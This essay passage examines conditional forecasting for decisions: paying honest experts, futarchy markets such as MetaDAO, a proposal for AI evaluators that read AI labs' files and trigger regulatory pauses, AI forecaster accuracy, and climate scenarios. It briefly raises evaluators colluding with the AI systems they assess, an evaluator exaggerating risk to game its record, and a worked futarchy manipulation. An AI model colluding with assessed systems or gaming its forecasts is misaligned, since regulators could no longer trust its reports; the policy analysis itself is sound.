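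*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion for cases where the decision maker doesn't know the expert's stakes. Suppose the expert could have either of two stakes, whatever they believe, and the decision maker asks only for the belief. Then the decision maker can guarantee exact honesty only by ignoring the answer when deciding.

### Other ways to check a forecast

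*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) suggests paying experts to forecast something the decision maker already knows. Suppose the government has run a secret pilot of each programme. A pilot goes well two thirds of the time if the full programme would succeed, and one third of the time if it would fail. An expert who gives A a 50% chance of success and B a 10% chance should forecast a 50% chance that A's pilot went well and about a 37% chance that B's did. The government can score both forecasts whichever programme it chooses, and use them to calculate the chance of success the expert gives each programme.

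An AI regulator could use unpublished test results in the same way, but only if someone knew how the results related to the harm. That can be hard to judge, as the virology test shows. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the decision maker learned the relationship over many similar decisions, which isn't possible with a danger that has never occurred.

Hudson proposes that forecasters compete instead. Each of two experts earns their own score minus the other's, and the government judges each programme by the more favourable of the two forecasts. If both report 5% for A and 10% for B, the government carries out B and they both earn nothing. If one of them reported 50% for A instead, the government would carry out A, and the honest expert would expect to gain about 20 cents at the other's expense. Neither can gain by steering the government towards the more predictable programme, because that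 would raise both scores equally.

This lets the government choose the best option every time, without putting a value on each outcome for the experts. But Hudson's main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they have different information, the more favourable forecast may be the less accurate one. Two copies of an AI system probably come closer to meeting this assumption than two human experts do. Even then, they have only a weak incentive to be accurate about the rejected options.

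Competition can also help a decision maker work out which outcomes to ask about. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) give the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. The company values exceeding its target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. Under a full forecast, the old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new software 7.45. Most of the new software's failures would be major. But if the expert gives only the total chance of failure, and the company assumes that half of failures would be major, the new software looks better, at 7.83 against 7.1.

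Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can always give a single expert a reason to draw the distinctions that matter. Adding a second expert, who can earn a reward by splitting a category in a way that changes the decision, gives the first a reason to include every important distinction.

### MetaDAO and other markets in use

MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, lets organisations make decisions with conditional markets in their own tokens. Traders can buy or sell the token on condition that a proposal passes, or on condition that it fails. According to Bankless' *The beauty of futarchy*, the proposal takes effect automatically if the average pass price is at least 3% above the fail price. One proposal, to destroy some of MetaDAO's tokens, passed against its team's wishes. Another closed a spin-off called mtnCapital and refunded its token holders.

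In June 2026, a market approved a plan to buy out holders of the ZKFG token and wind down the organisation. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take private* reports $647,450 of trading over three days. The pass price closed at $0.1614 and the fail price at $0.1545, a gap of about 4.5%. Since the plan went ahead, nobody will learn whether the token would have been worth $0.1545 without it.

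MetaDAO's rule involves no randomness, so it lacks the protection that Chen and colleagues describe. Token holders have a share in the organisation's success, much as Oesterheld and Conitzer recommend, but someone who stands to gain more from the proposal itself may be willing to lose money on the token. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives an example in which a proposal needs a 2% lead to pass. Someone proposes that an organisation pay $1 million to their own consulting company for work it doesn't need. The token would be worth $1 if the proposal failed and $0.98 if it passed, so the proposer has to hold the pass price at $1.02 and overpays by 4 cents a token. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the manipulation costs $400,000 and the proposer still gains $600,000 overall. The attack stops being profitable only when they sell 25 million.

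One reader replied that this may be more a problem in theory than in practice. Holders would expect an organisation that approved one such payment to approve others, so they would value the token at much less than $0.98 and sell more readily.

The same post recommends deciding some proposals at random to deal with selection bias in the prices. The organisation would usually follow the market's recommendation and cancel the bets. In the remaining cases, it would choose at random and let the bets stand. An organisation that decided a tenth of its proposals by coin flip would go against the market about 5% of the time. The post's author knows of no way to stop all the attacks without trusted reviewers, who would then have power over which proposals reached the market.

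Adoption has been growing from a low base. Pine Analytics reports six token launches in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each of the previous quarters (*MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*). The well-known Solana projects Jito and Drift have tried MetaDAO while also using a platform for ordinary voting. MetaDAO's founder admitted underestimating how hard people would find it to learn (Blockworks, *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*). Members of GnosisDAO, another crypto organisation, approved a more cautious nine-month pilot that kas.eth proposed in *GIP-145*. The pilot displays market prices beside each proposal but leaves the decision to voters.

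These cases show that people will trade in such markets and that organisations will act on the prices, but not that the decisions were better than those ordinary votes would have produced. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024), a talk from a company developing similar markets, lists controlled trials among the research still to be done.

### When one option could be catastrophic

A crypto organisation can probably survive carrying out an occasional bad proposal. A government that decided at random whether to allow a dangerous AI system would have to accept some chance of allowing it even if every forecaster expected a disaster. Chen and colleagues call such a commitment "possibly noncredible", and Hudson writes that people often can't make one. If the random choice went against the forecasts, the government would be under enormous pressure to ignore it. Forecasters who expected this would have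 little reason to be honest about the system, because they would know it wasn't going to be tried.

Making the government very unlikely to choose the option doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, and the expert's score is at most $1 before the government divides it by the probability of choosing the option.

| Chance of allowing the system | Expected loss from the random choice | Largest payment to the expert |
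|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | $100 | $1 billion |

Each thousandfold cut in the danger makes the largest payment a thousand times bigger. An expert would probably want more than $1 at stake before doing serious research, and with $1,000 at stake the last payment would be $1 trillion, which few experts would believe a government would pay.

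If the catastrophe is human extinction, the expert can collect only if it doesn't happen, and so earns most by forecasting zero risk. Paying part of the score in advance would correct this. Before the multiplier is applied, an expert who forecast a 10% risk could receive $0.19 as soon as the government allowed the system and another $0.80 if humanity survived. The expert would again do best by being honest, but the government would still have to be willing to allow the system.

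A government could instead rule out the intolerable options in advance and choose at random among the rest. That might work well for a choice between two ways of auditing AI companies. But the government would need an honest forecast of the harm an AI system would cause before deciding whether it was too dangerous to include in the draw. Random choice gives experts no reason to be honest about an option that isn't in the draw.

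## A proposal to regulate AI labs by forecast

A government could build its own forecasters and let them read AI companies' files, instead of paying experts to be honest about a dangerous AI system. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that AI models make these forecasts and that the forecasts determine when regulators step in.

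### How the tripwire would work

A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems from leading AI models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each would separately forecast the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming the company's current and planned research continues. They would also forecast more frequent events, such as the release dates of new models, so the agency could check their accuracy.

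If the probability of disaster passed a set threshold, the regulator would act. Abaluck thinks the most natural response is to pause the development of more advanced models while people audit the company's work. The evaluators would keep forecasting the probability of disaster if development resumed, and the pause would end once that probability had fallen for a fixed period.

Companies would have reasons to interfere with the evaluations, so Abaluck proposes that the agency not tell them which models it uses, and that deliberate concealment be punished with fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal charges. An evaluator built on one company's model might leak a rival's code, so the evaluators would run on isolated computers and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Abaluck also worries that evaluators might collude with the AI systems they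 assess, which is one reason to use models from several developers.

The forecast assumes that development continues, and the regulator doesn't need to know how likely that is because it makes that decision itself. It also doesn't need a separate estimate of how likely the company is to reach a dangerous capability, because the forecast already includes it. In the opening example, harm is 10% likely with capability X and 1% likely without it, and the safeguard is worth buying when the overall risk is above 4%. A capability tripwire does nothing until a model has X. An evaluator that reads the company's plans and estimates a 40% chance of X would forecast a risk of 4.6%, so the regulator could start on the safeguard before X arrives.

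This is the proposal's main advantage over if-then commitments. Abaluck argues that capabilities can be poor proxies for danger, as the virology test seems to have been, and that tests may detect a capability only after a more dangerous change that nobody was measuring. Access to the files also matters, because evaluators inside Anthropic could have read the forecasts that the company removed from METR's published assessment.

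Assuming that development continues also means that a high forecast isn't proved wrong just because it triggers a pause. But whenever the regulator steps in, the condition fails and nobody can check the forecast. An evaluator that exaggerated the risk only when it was already near the threshold could therefore cause repeated unnecessary pauses and still have an excellent record on the forecasts that anyone could score.

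### A question precise enough to bet on

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as exact as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, two exchanges where people bet real money on events. His example concerns a future OpenAI model.

| Part | Abaluck's example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Forecasters average over careful and careless releases |
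| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | One forecaster imagines a small outbreak and another a pandemic |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | A one-year risk and a fifty-year risk look alike |
| Region | Anywhere in the world | People disagree about whether deaths abroad count |
| Causal role | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially | An attack planned with a different model counts against GPT-7 |

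The wording about safeguards matters most to a regulator. Suppose the risk is 2% without them and 0.2% with them, and OpenAI is 90% likely to use them. A forecaster asked only about "the release of GPT-7" should answer 0.38%. That figure is wrong for a release with safeguards and for one without, and it doesn't show that safeguards might reduce the risk by 1.8 percentage points.

The dates still leave some ambiguity, because a release in June 2027 would allow two years for a disaster to occur, while a release on the last permitted day would allow only one. Counting twelve months from the release would fix this.

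The causal requirement is harder to fix. In Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (2026), the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh reject contracts that depend on what AI has "caused", because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Their example is a bet on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double. Abaluck's question has the same problem. Investigators might never learn what the attackers asked GPT-7, let alone whether they would have succeeded without it. The question could at least name a judge in advance, as the one about a METR finding did.

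### When to pause

Abaluck concedes that forecasts of how each regulation would change the risk are more relevant to a decision than forecasts of the risk itself. Suppose a biological disaster is 5% likely over the next year if a company continues its work. If the danger comes from its next model, a pause might cut the risk to 1%. If it comes from models that anyone can already download, a pause might cut it only to 4.9%. The tripwire would trigger a pause in both cases. In the second, the pause might last indefinitely, because the forecast risk if the company resumed work would stay near 5%.

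He defends the simpler forecast by arguing that the effect of a regulation depends heavily on its details. A high risk shows that some action is needed, but not which action. That is enough to justify an audit, which is fairly cheap, but it is a weak basis for an automatic pause. The regulator could ask the evaluators for a second forecast that assumes a pause, and act on the difference between the two.

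Abaluck gives only one figure for the threshold, saying that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. Ten consecutive years at a 10% risk would leave humanity with a 35% chance of survival, so a sensible threshold is probably much lower. In the treaty example, a ten-year halt did 5 units of harm and extinction did 100. If a one-year pause does a tenth as much harm as that halt, it is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, provided it doesn't merely postpone the danger. Abaluck accepts that even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown, but leaves the exact level to later work.

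Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks, but this can understate the total risk. Five unrelated disasters with a 3% chance each would give a headline of 3%, although the chance of at least one is 14%. Frequent updates can instead cause false alarms. If errors push a weekly forecast over the threshold 1% of the time, and each week's error is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41%. Abaluck would make the regulator wait before ending a pause. The regulator could also wait for a second high forecast before starting one, at least when the danger isn't immediate.

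The dashboard of AI-generated forecasts that tracks the risk of epidemics also covers AI catastrophes, and gives some idea of what evaluators might report. Its models search the web and update their forecasts every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). On 10 September 2026, their median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so a regulator with a threshold of 5% by that date would have had to decide which model to rely on. The one-year figure is a thousandth of Abaluck's 10%, even though it covers disasters well short of extinction.

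### How accurate AI forecasters are

When Abaluck compared AI models with people in June 2026, the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. He therefore proposed that superforecasters make less frequent forecasts alongside the evaluators until the models caught up. The models may have caught up by July, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark.

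Good Judgment, the company that had superforecasters estimate Carlsmith's six steps, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human score came from a single round in 2024. The institute had acknowledged this and planned a new round for autumn 2026. But AI systems have also done well against human forecasters in other contests. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasting systems, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August.

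The best AI systems, then, forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. The evidence is weaker for questions without a market price. On part of ForecastBench, forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, reliably beat that price, and that 442 did worse. An evaluator forecasting a disaster at one company would usually have no such price to copy.

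AI systems are also weak on conditional questions. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on such questions about a year before his November 2026 essay, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. For causal questions, which Abaluck considers the most relevant, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results. This gives them a correct answer to check the forecast against, which they never have with real policies, but a game is much simpler than a country.

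### Whether the skill carries over to disasters

Disasters are too rare for us to judge how well an evaluator predicts them. If an evaluator gave each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and none happened, we could reasonably conclude that its forecasts were too high, because there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no disasters if the forecasts were right. If it had forecast only ten disasters, we would learn almost nothing from the same result.

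Abaluck would instead test evaluators on related events that happen more often, such as security incidents, benchmark scores and a model's attempts to persuade people to buy a product. He would also have them forecast how much one AI model can speed up the training of another. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times faster, while a skilled person made it four times faster.

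Many of these tests measure how well an evaluator predicts what AI will be able to do, but they are a much weaker measure of how well it predicts whether a capability will lead to a disaster. In the biology studies, forecasters underestimated AI's progress on the virology test but overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. A good record of forecasting P(X) is therefore only weak evidence that an evaluator can forecast P(H|X).

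Even P(X) has been hard to forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Alexander adds that top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of math problems) in 2026.

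An evaluator with the same bias would raise the alarm late, and the error could be large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Access to a company's files should help, because they contain much of the evidence about its next model. Abaluck would test this by comparing the evaluators' forecasts with those of superforecasters and prediction markets.

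### What the public markets offer

Abaluck also wants evaluators to use market prices as evidence, but few good prices exist. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* reports that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of trading on Polymarket. Conditional questions about AI disasters are mostly on Manifold, where people bet with play money called mana, and on Metaculus, where forecasters earn scores rather than money.

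Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100* is a market on how likely AI is to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, under conditions taken from the conditional-tree study. will_aldred (2024) posted a similar question on Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* Two other Manifold markets are about what AI researchers will think: *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* and *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is reached*.

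| Question | Platform and date | Forecast | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population below 5,000, if an AI catastrophe meets an inadequate response by 2050 | Manifold, May 2026 | 66% | 2 traders and 230 mana across eight conditions |
| Population below 5,000, if AI locks many people out of basic services by 2030 | Manifold, May 2026 | 34% | same market |
| Population below 5,000 because of AI, with no condition | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2% | 76 forecasters |
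| Humans extinct five years after AGI | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2% | 142 forecasters |
| Experts' median chance of an extremely bad outcome, if human-level AI exists, is above 5% in their next survey | Manifold, May 2026 | 69% | 49 traders, 3,300 mana |
| Researchers' median estimate of doom is above 20% once AGI exists | Manifold, March 2025 | 60% | 15 traders |

The prices in the first market are barely consistent with each other. A population below 5,000 was 45% likely if someone shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 and 13% likely if nobody did, so the overall risk had to be at least 13%. But the same outcome was 13% likely if deep learning revenue doubled every two years until 2030 and 5% likely if it didn't, so the overall risk could be at most 13%. Both pairs of prices can be right only if the shutdown is impossible and the doubling is certain. Metaculus had put the same overall risk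 at 2%, so an evaluator's estimate would depend mostly on which of the two sites it used.

### Why so few people trade

Long waits discourage traders even when they are sure a price is wrong. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is 2%. A trader can bet against it by buying a contract that pays $1 in 24 years if it doesn't happen. If savings earn 4% a year, that contract is worth 38 cents today. The price of a contract that pays $1 if the catastrophe does happen could therefore rise to 62 cents before anyone had a financial reason to bet against it, unless the exchange paid interest on the money. With a wait of one year, the limit would be about 6 cents.

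Refunds reduce the incentive further. A trader who expects to make 5 cents on a conditional contract if the condition is met, and thinks the condition is 5% likely, expects to make only a quarter of a cent overall. The trader still can't use the money until the market settles.

Bets on extinction have the same flaw as payments to experts who forecast it, since nobody could collect if it happened. The two traders behind the 66% on Manifold were therefore probably expressing an opinion rather than seeking a profit. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of similar questions, described such markets as polls weighted by how much mana each person spends. Metaculus simply encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs on these questions, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten explained. The markets on future surveys of researchers can pay out because the researchers will still be alive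 to answer, but these markets predict the researchers' opinions rather than the danger.

Abaluck's GPT-7 question avoids much of this because its deadline is only a few years away and most traders would survive a disaster that killed a million people.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh think money could solve the shortage of traders. They propose that AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropists sponsor markets on AI's effects by paying people who offer to trade at competitive prices. Their first contracts would cover employment and wages one, two and five years ahead, using official US statistics on about 830 occupations. Others would cover AI capabilities. Each contract would need an outcome that anyone can verify and that is too large for traders to manipulate, a data source that will keep publishing, and enough public interest. The economists don't know how much sponsorship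 would be enough.

The contracts on capabilities would be the most useful to a regulator because they would provide an estimate of P(X). But if prices could help trigger a pause, AI companies would have a conflict of interest as sponsors. A company that would lose $1 billion from a pause could afford to lose several million dollars holding down the price of a risk contract. Traders can manipulate the price even if they can't manipulate the outcome, and conditional prices can mislead even without manipulation.

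AI may make thin markets less of a problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that hundreds of AI agents will be able to bet on each question at almost no cost. However, if similar models set the prices and then relied on them when evaluating, agreement between the evaluators and the market would be very weak evidence that either was right. The agency should therefore record each evaluator's forecast before showing it any prices.

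## Climate scenarios published without probabilities

Climate scientists have given governments conditional forecasts for more than 25 years, mostly without putting a probability on the condition. The condition is an emissions scenario, which describes how much greenhouse gas people might release over a century, along with the population, economy and technology behind those emissions. Researchers feed the scenario into climate models to estimate how much warming would follow.

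Climate researchers carefully estimate P(H|X), here the probability of a given amount of warming if the world follows a particular emissions scenario. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives a median estimate of 3.3°C of warming by 2100 under the highest scenario in the newest set, with a 90% chance that warming will be between 2.6°C and 4.4°C. But the scenario's developers don't estimate how likely the world is to follow it.

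### The dispute over the 2000 scenarios

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios from six modelling teams, sorted into four families. One family, A1, contained three groups with different energy technologies, including a fossil-fuel-intensive group called A1FI. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* describes all 40 as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The IPCC named no best guess, and it left out only outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios, according to its summary for policymakers.

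The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to omitting probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) summarised his argument that if experts don't supply probabilities, decision makers will inevitably make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control bias.

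The 2000 scenarios show how arbitrary readers' own probabilities could be. Two readers could both claim to treat the scenarios as equally valid and still give A1FI different probabilities. If one gives each of the four families the same probability and divides A1's share equally among its three groups, A1FI gets 8%. If the other gives the same probability to each of the six groups (three in A1 and one in each of the other families), A1FI gets 17%.

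*Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) replied to Schneider two months later that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the 2000 scenarios, argued that emissions depend on human choices, which have no frequencies to measure. Unlike a physics experiment, the century can't be repeated to count how often people give up coal.

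Experts can give probabilities without frequencies to base them on. Tetlock's experts did so for political events that would happen only once, and he could still score their forecasts. But nobody has a track record of forecasting emissions 80 years ahead, so a government would have little basis for choosing between two experts who disagreed.

Countries negotiating a climate treaty can manage without knowing how likely each scenario is. They can compare the warming Hausfather reports for two scenarios, 2.9°C with today's policies and 1.8°C with rapid emissions cuts, and ask whether avoiding the extra 1.1°C is worth the cost. A city planning a sea wall does need the probabilities, because it can't choose which scenario happens.

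### How a worst case became "business as usual"

As Schneider had predicted, many people supplied their own odds for a pathway called RCP8.5, which researchers published in 2011. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the pathway assumed a tripling of carbon dioxide emissions by 2100 and a fivefold increase in coal use. In this pathway, people would turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil ran short.

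RCP8.5 described a world without climate policy, and its emissions were higher than in about 90% of the published scenarios for such a world. That 90% is a share of model runs, so it doesn't mean that emissions would have a 10% chance of being at least as high if governments did nothing.

The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientific and popular writing widely described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which many readers would take to mean the most likely future. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The habit predates RCP8.5. In *The worst-case scenario* (2009), Schneider himself called A1FI "business as usual", although he knew that the team that wrote the 2000 scenarios had been unable to agree on which was most probable.

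High-emission scenarios also became a standard tool. RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, was one of four priority scenarios in the next round of climate modelling. Most modelling teams ran those four, and the resulting simulations became by far the most used of that round, according to Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*.

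In *Emissions* (January 2020), Hausfather and Peters called on researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They thought it was becoming less plausible every year because clean energy had become cheaper and coal use had levelled off. They also suggested giving scenarios probabilities. Some specialists in planning under uncertainty objected that a single set of best estimates could make decision makers falsely certain and lead to costly adjustments later.

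Schwalm and colleagues (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Its total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total. They also found it the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and considered its emissions in 2100 still highly plausible.

The match with past emissions is good evidence that RCP8.5 was useful for studying the next few decades, which was the use they stressed most, but weak evidence about 2100, because most of the scenario's growth in coal use was still to come. Later figures support the critics' view. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), citing the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, reports that global greenhouse gas emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016. If that continued, emissions in 2100 would be about 80% above 2025 levels, a large rise but well short of what RCP8.5 assumed.

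The label also distorted estimates of what climate policy had achieved. Someone who thought the world had been heading for RCP8.5 would credit policy and cheaper technology with preventing about 1.7°C of warming by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues start instead from the average of the scenarios without new climate policy, about 3.5°C, and put the reduction at 0.7°C. They acknowledge that nobody can know where the world was heading.

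### What the newest scenarios leave open

The seven scenarios that Van Vuuren and colleagues designed for the next IPCC report have a much lower top end. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives 2028 or 2029 as the expected date of that report. Hausfather ran the highest scenario of each generation and the new medium one through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | Published | Median warming by 2100 | 5–95% range |
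|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | late 2010s | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium | 2026 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |

Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" But the estimate of warming under RCP8.5 was conditional on that scenario's emissions, so it can be right even if those emissions never occur.

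Lower emissions in the highest scenario don't rule out a very hot century, since the climate may be more sensitive than the median estimate. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of at least 4°C at about 2% under a preliminary version of the medium scenario. Their range for the high scenario suggests roughly 13%. If those were the only two possible scenarios, the overall chance would be about 3% for someone who thought the high one 10% likely, and about 7.5% for someone who thought it 50% likely.

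The scenarios' developers still decline to assign them probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge recent attempts to estimate probabilities for future emissions, but say these estimates depend on subjective judgements that the research community doesn't widely share. Narayanan and Kapoor object to probabilities of AI catastrophe on similar grounds.

The 2026 scenarios do contain some judgements of likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible only if its likelihood is more than negligible. They designed the high scenario to be "as high as plausible" and the lowest to be "as low as plausible", and expect people to consider both less likely than the ones in between. These judgements are more helpful than calling 40 scenarios equally valid, but a city still can't tell whether "less likely" means 20% or 1%.

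Their judgement that the high scenario is plausible is also conditional. All seven scenarios assume that climate change does no damage to economies or ecosystems, so that other researchers can calculate the damage without counting it twice. This assumption matters most in the high scenario, where the damage would be greatest and might reduce emissions or provoke governments to act.

The medium scenario could become the new "business as usual". It keeps 2025 policies in place for the rest of the century, and its results are close to other current estimates. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C by 2100 (range 2.2°C to 3.4°C). The UN Environment Programme's figure is 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

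All of these figures depend on what governments do, and Van Vuuren and colleagues warn readers not to treat the medium scenario as the most likely. Policies rarely stay the same for long. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies was 3.6°C in 2015, and anyone who took it as an unconditional forecast has since had to lower it by 0.9°C.

### Testing plans instead of predicting emissions

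Some planners have tried to make decisions that depend less on the missing probabilities. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) contrasts two ways of using expert knowledge. In the usual one, which the paper calls "predict-then-act", experts agree on probabilities and analysts then look for the plan with the best expected result. In the other, analysts start with the available plans and look for the futures in which each would fail.

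Robust decision making is a computer-based version of the second approach. Analysts generate a large set of plausible futures and calculate how each plan performs in every one. They look for a robust plan, one that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. Then they look for what its failures have in common and try to revise the plan to prevent them.

Analysts may use thousands of randomly generated cases with either approach. Those using predict-then-act might report that average warming is 3°C or that a plan's expected benefit is 10 units, while those using robust decision making might report that the plan fails mainly when the climate is very sensitive and clean energy stays expensive. A government can then ask whether a cheap precaution would help in those cases.

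Lempert and colleagues illustrate the method with a 2002 study by Lempert and Schlesinger on how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Each plan in the study combined an initial rate of cuts with a set of signs that governments would use to decide whether to speed up or slow down. One plan was robust across much of the range that Lempert and Schlesinger considered. Most of the uncertainties made little difference to the choice of plan, but it did matter whether climate change would do drastic damage and whether the climate would vary a great deal.

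Lempert and Schlesinger then reintroduced probabilities by mapping which plan was best for each combination of the probabilities of drastic damage and high variability. Governments could use the map without agreeing on exact figures. A government could also see what probabilities it would have to assign to justify rejecting the robust plan. This was advice from researchers, and no government is known to have based its emissions policy on it.

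A city choosing a sea wall, with invented costs, illustrates the arithmetic behind such a map. A low wall is enough if the sea rises slowly, but if it rises fast, a flood costs the city 100 units. A high wall is safe in both cases. The city could also build a low wall on stronger foundations and pay to raise it later if necessary.

| Plan | Total cost if the sea rises slowly | Total cost if it rises fast |
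|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 110 |
| High wall | 30 | 30 |
| Low wall that the city can raise | 14 | 36 |

If the city had only the first two plans, the high wall would survive both futures but cost 20 units more than necessary if the sea rose slowly. Let p be the probability of a fast rise. The low wall has an expected cost of 10 + 100p, compared with 30 for the high wall, so the high wall is cheaper on average only when p is above 20%. The city can't learn whether p is above 20% by testing the walls against more futures.

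The wall that the city can raise makes this judgement much easier. Its expected cost, 14 + 22p, is the lowest of the three when p is between about 5% and 73%. Two engineers who put p at 10% and 60% would disagree about which of the first two plans is better, but they can agree on this one. An engineer who puts p at 3% should still prefer the plain low wall, even though it fails in one of the two futures, because stronger foundations are not worth 4 units as protection against something so unlikely.

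The adaptable plan also depends on the city noticing the fast rise in time. Suppose the city has a one in four chance of noticing too late and suffering the flood after paying for the stronger foundations. The plan's average cost in a fast rise then increases from 36 to 55.5 units, and the plan is the best choice only when p is between about 7% and 39%. This may be why variability mattered in Lempert and Schlesinger's study, since large natural swings could hide the trend a government needs to see before it changes course.

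Lempert and colleagues don't claim that their approach avoids subjective judgement. Analysts choose the models, the range of futures and the plans to test, and a plan may look robust only because nobody included the future in which it fails. The 2000 scenarios, for example, included no "disaster" scenario, so a city that used only those scenarios would not have tested its walls against one.

They also accept that predict-then-act is probably more useful when science can define a problem well or when there are few ways to hedge. The sea wall is a favourable case because stronger foundations let the city delay its decision at little cost. If the ground were too soft for them, the city would have to choose between the first two walls and judge whether a fast rise was more than 20% likely.

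## AI scenarios, with and without probabilities

Climate researchers publish scenarios in sets and mostly decline to say how likely each one is. The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a single story intended as a forecast. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which automates programming, then the rest of AI research, and builds superintelligence during 2027. In the more hopeful of the story's two endings, the company slows down. In the other, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

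Governments have published AI scenarios without probabilities, while a 2026 survey of economists and other groups gave a probability for each of its three scenarios.

### How likely the story was meant to be

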